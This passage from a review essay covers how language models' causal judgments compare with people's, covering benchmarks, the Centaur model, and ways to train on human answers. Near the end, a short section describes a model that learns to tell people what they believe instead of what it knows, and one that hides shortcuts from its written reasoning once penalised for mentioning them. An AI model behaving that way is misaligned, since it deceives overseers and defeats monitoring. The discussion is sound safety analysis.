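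Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold other facts as they were while we remove the throw. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed gives the same result for Billy's throw. The definition gets this case right, but it counts both the professor and the assistant as causes, so it can't explain by itself why people choose the professor.

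The procedure first has the language model list the events, their order and whether each one happened. Next, the model judges whether each possible cause was necessary, was sufficient, met Halpern and Pearl's definition, broke a norm, or was something a person did knowing that harm could follow. Finally, an algorithm uses these judgments to produce an answer. If an outcome needed several causes together, the algorithm returns "yes" for any that broke a norm or were done knowing that harm could follow. Otherwise it returns "yes" only for one that bears more responsibility than the others because of its place in the order of events. It returns "yes" for the professor because he broke a rule. It returns "no" for the assistant, who didn't break one, presumably didn't foresee the problem, and took the pens at the same time as the professor.

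Zhang and colleagues first used an existing set of 187 questions whose answers come from published experiments on people. The procedure raised GPT-4's accuracy on the 141 questions about causes from 62.5% to 74.6%. On all 187 questions, which include some about whether a person acted intentionally, GPT-4 reached 75.5%, compared with 69.6% for the average person. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judges causes better than people do, because the answer counted as correct is the one most people gave, even if the vote was 51 to 49. A person who often sides with a large minority therefore gets a low score.

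They then built a larger set of 1,093 stories, most of them written by GPT-4o as new versions of the originals. On this set they checked how much each stage of the procedure contributed (percentage correct):

| | No help | First stage | First two stages | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
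| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 69.7 |

For three of these four models, nearly all the improvement came from the algorithm. Judging the separate factors helped little until the models were given a way to combine them. This fits MoCa's finding that a model can recognise a factor without weighing it as people do.

However, the larger set of rewritten stories favours the algorithm, because Zhang and colleagues used it to check the official answers, and every story passed. A language model that judged all the factors as they did would therefore get every rewritten story right, whether or not people would agree with the answers. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged only 65.75%. The original 187 questions are better evidence, because their answers came from other researchers' experiments. The algorithm may also be wrong about stories in which two people act at once and either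 act would have been enough. It has the language model compare the two people's responsibility by norms and intentions, which would tend to pick out the rule-breaker as the cause, whereas people seem to pick the other person.

### Judging causes from pictures

Someone judging a cause from a picture has to work out which events matter, which a story would state. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) showed five models pictures of block towers and asked how responsible one block was for keeping the others up. Four models gave the same rating every time. GPT-4V's ratings varied with the picture, but they were much more weakly related to people's average ratings than a typical person's were.

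They also used still pictures of Gerstenberg's colliding balls, with arrows for the paths. When asked whether B would have gone through the gate without A, GPT-4V always answered 100. But most of the models failed to identify which way the balls were moving, although the instructions specified that they always moved from right to left. The models may therefore have failed because they misread the pictures. Giving newer models the same paths both as pictures and as coordinates would separate this problem from poor reasoning about what would have happened without A. The researchers didn't ask whether A *caused* the outcome, so the ball test measures an ability that people use in causal judgments, not the judgments themselves.

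### Less understanding or a different use of the word

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows why disagreement about "the cause" is hard to interpret. Tom tells his gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser, because mixing two can damage plants. Alex tells Benni that this fertiliser is in the green can, which actually contains a different one. Benni uses the green can, and the plants that receive both fertilisers dry out. Most people say that Benni did not cause this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that he did, explaining that the plants would have been fine without his action, but it also noted that he had been misinformed and hadn't meant any harm.

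Claude had understood the events, including the facts that lead people to excuse Benni. It gave a different answer because it counted any necessary factor as a cause, as Mill and Lewis would have done. Woodward argues that picking out the cause of an event is only one of several kinds of causal judgment, and that no single concept of cause underlies them all. On that view, a language model that ignores norms can still have an accurate causal model and pass every test made up of what-if questions.

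A model that picks out the same causes as people may still give poor advice. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation (2025)* argues that a speaker should cite the cause that is most useful to the listener. Someone who asks what caused a house fire does not want to hear about oxygen. But an accident investigator may be better served by a list of everything that contributed, because naming only the worker who broke a rule can draw attention away from a faulty machine. Human judgment is the right standard for how people use the word "cause", but it is not enough to determine which answer is more helpful.

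Asking several questions about the same story would show where a language model differs from people:

| Question about the pens | What an unusual answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Would a pen have been left if the professor hadn't taken one? | A different causal model |
| Did either of them break a rule? | A failure to notice the norm |
| Whose behaviour should change to stop this happening again? | A failure to use the norm when choosing what to change |
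| Who caused the problem? | If the other answers match people's, a different use of "cause" |

The last question should come in two forms, "Did the professor cause the problem?" and "Would most people say that the professor caused it?" A language model that matches people's answers only on the second can predict how people use the word "cause" but doesn't use it that way itself. Prompt writers already draw this distinction. One prompt in *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally (2026)* includes the statement that for an ordinary person "being necessary is not enough on its own". If such an instruction alone makes a model's answers match people's, the original disagreement was probably about what "cause" means.

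## Whether divergence could be used to train or evaluate language models

Researchers could use the divergence between people and a language model to change the model as well as to describe it. If a model explains away much more strongly than people do, for example, its developer could fine-tune it until the gap closes. Whether this would improve the model depends on whose answers were better, which the divergence doesn't reveal. A developer therefore has three options:

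| Use | What the developer does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards human answers | Rewards the model for answering as people do | The model has to predict or imitate people |
| Training towards computed answers | Rewards the model for matching a formal calculation | The question fixes every number |
| Flagging cases for review | Leaves the model alone and shows the largest gaps to a person | Nobody yet knows who is right |

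### A penalty for disagreeing with people

Training adjusts a language model so as to lower a number called the *loss*. A simple loss that includes human answers would be

total loss = task loss + λ × divergence.

The task loss measures how badly the model does its task, such as answering questions whose answers are known. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how heavily the model is penalized for disagreeing with people. If λ is 0, people's answers have no effect. As λ grows, the model learns to copy people even where this makes it worse at the task.

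Suppose the lawn is wet, the sprinkler was off, and a language model puts the probability of rain at 0.891. People say 0.684, because they expect more unmentioned causes and think the stated ones weaker. The *squared error* of an answer q is (1 − q)² if it rained and q² if it didn't. Over many such nights, the average errors would be:

| Answer | If the stated causes are complete | If people's assumptions hold |
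|---|---|---|
| 0.891 | 0.097 | 0.259 |
| 0.684 | 0.140 | 0.216 |
| 0.788 (halfway) | 0.108 | 0.227 |

Changing the model's answer to match people's raises its expected squared error by 0.043 if the stated causes are complete and lowers it by 0.043 if people's assumptions hold, even though the divergence is the same in both cases.

If the task loss were the squared distance from 0.891 and the divergence the squared distance from 0.684, a model trained with a λ of 1 would learn the halfway answer. That answer is a reasonable hedge because it is never far wrong. In this example, the best λ equals the odds that people's assumptions hold. A developer who thinks there is a one in five chance that they hold, which is odds of 1 to 4, should set λ to 0.25, and the model will learn to answer 0.850.

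But a single λ applies to every question, and the odds that people are right vary from question to question. They may well be right to allow for a cause the question doesn't mention, such as a neighbour's hose. They are wrong if they commit a Markov violation because they imagined only a few cases of two causes that are in fact independent. A penalty with one λ would teach the model both responses.

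No published study seems to have trained a language model directly on the divergence between fitted causal models. Dettki and colleagues fitted causal models to people and language models, but only to compare them. To train on such a comparison, a developer would have to ask a set of questions and fit the leak and causal strengths before calculating a single penalty. That penalty wouldn't identify which of the model's answers should change.

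The causal model would also have to fit the answers well. In the 2025 study, even the more flexible causal model missed Gemini Pro's answers by 23.4 points on average, compared with less than 13 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Pushing Gemini Pro's fitted parameters towards the students' would have relied on a poor description of how Gemini Pro answered. And since a change of five points in one answer can nearly triple a fitted leak, much of the penalty could be noise. Comparing the two fitted models' predictions would be safer, because different parameters that fit the same answers often give similar predictions.

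### Centaur and its tests

Researchers have, however, trained a language model directly on people's answers. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices. About 60,000 people made these choices in 160 psychology experiments, a few of them on causal reasoning. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text and trained the model only to predict the person's choices.

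Centaur's training loss, *cross-entropy*, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's choices plus an amount that training can't change. So Centaur learned from the divergence in the formula above, with no task loss.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people and experiments that were not in its training data. Each score below is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.58 to 56%.

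| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Fine-tuning helped in every test, so some of what Centaur learned carried over to new experiments. The result in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had fitted the specialised model to the version with two options. Centaur also did about as well as Llama on standard AI benchmarks, which suggests that training on human choices needn't damage a model's other abilities.

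### What Centaur may have learned instead

People's earlier choices partly predict their later ones. Someone who has pressed the left button five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur beat the specialised models even when the text described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the history of choices.

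Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of choices, it did so on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The result with the order to choose J is weak evidence for this, because Centaur was meant to predict a person who, according to the rest of the text, wasn't following the order. The result with the instructions removed isn't decisive either, because the text still described each event and its reward. The result with bare lists of choices is much stronger evidence that Centaur exploits habits in people's choice sequences. But Centaur did better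 with the original text than with any altered version, so it doesn't rely only on these habits.

A model can also predict people well without behaving like them. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A program that usually repeats the last choice will predict most choices correctly, since people seldom switch, but it won't adapt to the swap when it plays by itself. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but adapted less when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched.

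The choices in that test came from a simple learning program, not from people. But Centaur differed from people in a second task. People explored more when they had more turns left, but Centaur didn't. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task using a different measure, so the disagreement is unresolved. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

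There is also some evidence that Centaur imitates people well enough to be useful in some research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice from experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. Some of these theories also held for people in experiments that the agents hadn't used.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This matters little for prediction, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes that training on human answers will give a language model people's causal model, because Centaur's low divergence could come largely from predicting that people will repeat themselves.

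### Teaching reasons along with choices

One response is to train a model on people's reasons as well as their choices. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried this with multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text. The task was to pick the odd one out of three objects. Earlier research had used 4.7 million human judgments to describe objects along 66 dimensions, such as how metallic they are. For each set of three, E and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to the choice. A language model then wrote a reason based on that dimension, and the multimodal models learned to give both the reason and the choice.

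To stop the models from forgetting other skills, the researchers used a combined loss:

total loss = odd-one-out loss + λ × loss on general examples.

Here λ weights the general training, so a higher λ means less imitation of people. On more than 450,000 new sets of objects, agreement with people rose from 53.4% to 56.8% for the smallest model and from 55.4% to 56.2% for the largest. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 68.7%. Even the model with the highest agreement, 57.0%, had closed less than a third of its original gap to the ceiling.

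As a side effect of the training, all three models improved by three to four points on one general benchmark and got worse by up to 3.6 points on another. The improvement may have come from the general examples, which made up about three-quarters of the training data.

The main weakness is that nobody asked people for their reasons. A calculation picked the dimension and a language model put it into words, so the models learned reasons that *would* justify each choice. Training on causal explanations would carry the same risk if a language model wrote the explanations after the fact, because the trained models might learn to tell a plausible causal story about an answer they reached in some other way.

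### Training towards computed answers

When a question gives every number needed to work out the answer, a developer can reward correct answers without using people's answers. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models causal graphs with ten yes-or-no variables and all the probabilities, then asked questions at each of Pearl's three levels. They trained the models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to reward.

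An answer earned 0.8 for being correct and up to 0.2 for its format. It counted as correct if, after rounding, its *total variation distance* from the computed answer was less than 0.01. For a yes-or-no variable, this distance is the difference between the two probabilities. The reward used divergence as a pass mark instead of a gradual penalty, so if the right answer was 0.89, answers of 0.80 and 0.10 both earned nothing for correctness.

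The researchers compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning models to give the computed answer immediately. In models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning worked better on questions about association and intervention. It also worked better when models were tested on a different level from the one they were trained on. It reduced mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation.

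The method did not work better for models trained and tested on counterfactuals, or for models with 3 billion parameters, which stopped working through the steps and guessed. It seems to strengthen reasoning a model can already partly do. Some of its advantage came from writing out the reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned in writing, with no extra training, beat one that had been fine-tuned to answer immediately.

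In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models on short computer programs with a hidden number. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to x and prints 6 when x is 1. To say what it would have printed if x had been 3, the solver has to work out that the hidden number is 5 and keep it fixed, which gives 8. If the hidden number is revealed, this becomes a simpler question about an intervention. Capable models of 2025, such as o4-mini, were 25% to 40% less accurate when they had to infer the number.

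The programs used for training contained only "if" and "else" statements. Fine-tuning small models on a stronger model's written solutions improved their accuracy on similar programs by about 40%, but lowered it on programs with a different structure. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new structures to between 1.5 and 2 times its original level, and helped with math word problems.

It would be too simple to conclude that only reinforcement learning transfers. In the CauSim study, Astorga and colleagues fine-tuned a model on written solutions too, but these were the model's own correct attempts, and the gains did transfer. Copying another model's working may be the problem, and not fine-tuning as such. The CauSim results also show how partial the transfer was (percentage of questions correct):

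| Model | Nonsense systems, like those in training | Medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Small model after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The small model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the kind of system it was trained on, but scored far lower than GPT-5.5 on medical systems. These scores are low partly because the model had to predict every variable correctly, which makes lucky guesses rare. Training worked best when the systems grew gradually from two variables to eight. A model could also learn from systems it wrote itself, because running the program gave the correct answers.

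Transfer can also be tested in ways other than changing the subject. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) also tests whether training on some of the relationships in a chain A → B → C improves answers about the others. A model that has learned to combine causal links should pass this test, but one that has memorised separate answers might not.

In all three recent studies, the questions described the whole system except the values the model had to infer, and CauSim's systems also mostly left out chance. Such questions don't teach a model how likely it is that something unmentioned wet the lawn. If human answers can add anything, it is probably information about how likely these unmentioned causes are.

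### Sending disagreements to a person

A developer who doesn't know who is right can use divergence to choose which cases a person should examine. Binz and colleagues did something similar in a study of how people choose between two products after seeing which of four experts rated each one positively. DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This rule predicted people's choices better than three older theories, but not as well as Centaur.

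The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and worked out for themselves why the rule failed. In all of these choices, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the rule's strict tie-break with a weighted average, which improved its fit from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), about level with Centaur's 72.5.

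The same approach would suit causal judgments. A reviewer who saw a gap between 0.891 and 0.684 would ask both people and the model how often the lawn is wet after a night with neither rain nor sprinkler. If people say 30% and the model says 10%, they disagree about a fact that someone can check by observing the lawn. If they agree on that figure, on how often the lawn is wet after rain alone, and on how often it rains, then at least one side has reasoned inconsistently.

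Reviewers would need to ignore gaps that could be due to chance. If individual answers typically lie 20 points from the average, the average of 48 people's answers is uncertain by about three points, and the average of five people's answers by about nine. With 48 people, a gap of 21 points deserves attention, but a gap of four probably doesn't.

Flagging also misses every mistake that people and the model share, such as expecting a stove to heat soup that is on a table, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Flagging is still the safest of the three uses, because a misleading divergence wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't change the model.

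### Mistakes copied from people

A model trained on human answers will learn people's mistakes along with their knowledge. In one of Centaur's tasks, people choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but occasionally to the other. Somebody who finds treasure after an unusual flight should choose the other ship next, because it usually goes to that planet. Many people choose the same ship again. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) classes this habit as suboptimal, whereas Binz and colleagues consider it a strength that Centaur reproduced the full range of human strategies. Both judgments are reasonable, because reproducing people's mistakes is desirable in a simulated participant but not in an adviser.

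Training a language model to match people's answers to causal questions could make its answers worse. Most recent models avoid the Markov violations that the students made, and on everyday stories the most accurate models matched people less well than a weaker model did.

A developer could avoid much of this by training on people's assumptions rather than their conclusions. People would estimate how often the lawn is wet with neither cause and with each cause alone, and a program would calculate everything else. If they said 30% with neither cause and 65% with rain alone, and put the chance of rain at 50%, the program would calculate a probability of 0.684 that it had rained when the lawn was wet and the sprinkler was off. The model would then learn what people know about lawns without learning their errors in combining probabilities, though their estimates could still be wrong.

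Developers already train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Nie and colleagues found that this brought models' causal and moral judgments closer to people's. Errors in the ratings therefore matter even if no one adds a divergence to the loss. The AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error, which skews many raters' judgments in the same direction. The agenda especially emphasises cases where a model has more knowledge of a task than its raters.

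It proposes research on remedies such as pooling raters' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, and letting raters discuss a case or consult another AI system. Pooling reduces individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose each rater's answer is off by 20 points at random and by another 10 points in the same direction as everyone else's. Averaging 100 raters cuts the random error to two points but leaves the shared error at 10. Weighting by confidence helps only if people are less confident when they are wrong, and discussion can spread a mistake as well as correct it.

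It also matters who rates what. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. If users rate the answers to their own questions, a system trained on the ratings can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the person, because expertise influences both the question and the preference. In the same way, if engineers judged all the stories about machines and students judged all those about society, a difference between the topics might only be a difference between the groups. Assigning stories to people at random would solve this, though the average judgement could still suit neither group.

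### Lower divergence without better reasoning

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu worried that a model trained on human judgments might learn to say what people would believe, even when it had worked out something else. Suppose a language model has read the sprinkler's service log and can tell that a valve is stuck, although the control panel shows the sprinkler running. People who see only the panel expect a wet lawn. A truthful model would predict a dry lawn, while one that had learned to say what people believe would predict a wet one. The two models would give the same answer on nights when the panel is right, so training on those nights couldn't distinguish them.

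A penalty for divergence makes this problem worse, because it rewards the model for agreeing with what people believe. Developers can include cases in which they know people have been misled, and reward the true answer. This would help, but it would not cover the cases that matter most, in which the developers have been misled too.

A model may also learn to lower the measured number without changing the behaviour it is meant to reflect. Suppose a developer penalises a language model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could take fewer shortcuts, or it could take just as many and stop mentioning them. Both would lower the penalty, but the second would also make the shortcuts harder to find.

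A divergence measured from written explanations could fail in the same way. A model could learn to mention a neighbour's hose, as people do, and still give advice that ignores it. Penalising only final answers would leave the reasoning more informative, but a model could still learn to give human-like answers to questions that look like the test.

Developers can reduce this risk by using one measure for training and another for evaluation. If a model has trained on the 11 collider questions, its divergence on those questions is no longer good evidence of how it reasons, but its choices of experiments or its bets might still be.

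### An experiment on training with divergence

Researchers could test the idea with simulated systems whose probabilities they know. A story would describe each system and give figures for the causes it mentions. Half of the systems would also contain causes that the story leaves out. These should be causes that a sensible reader might expect, such as dew, so that people's background knowledge could help.

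The researchers would then train copies of one language model on human answers, on computed answers, and on both together with several values of λ. They would train another copy on human answers shuffled between questions, to show how much of any improvement comes from just learning how people use the scale. They would train every copy only on chains and colliders, then test it on other structures, such as one cause with two effects that together produce a third.

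Each copy's answers would be scored against three reference standards: a new group of people, a calculation that treats the stated causes as complete, and the simulated system itself. The pattern across the three would show what training on human answers had taught:

| What the model learned | Distance from people | Distance from the calculation | Distance from the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
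| Sensible assumptions about unmentioned causes | Falls | Rises | Falls where such causes exist, rises elsewhere |
| People's errors in reasoning | Falls | Rises | Rises in both kinds of system |
| A habit tied to the training questions | Falls only on familiar structures | Rises on familiar structures | Little change on new structures |

Some stories should state that nothing else could have caused the effect. In those stories, a model that had learned sensible assumptions would drop them and move back towards the calculation, while a model that had only learned to give less extreme answers would not.

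Finally, the researchers would look at behaviour that the training never rewarded or penalised. They could offer each copy bets, let it choose experiments, or ask it for advice without mentioning causes. Suppose training lowers a copy's stated probability of rain from 0.891 to 0.684. The copy should no longer pay 80 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rained. If it still does, training has changed its stated probability but not its betting. If its bets also change and earn more in systems it has never seen, it has learned something true about the world from the human answers.
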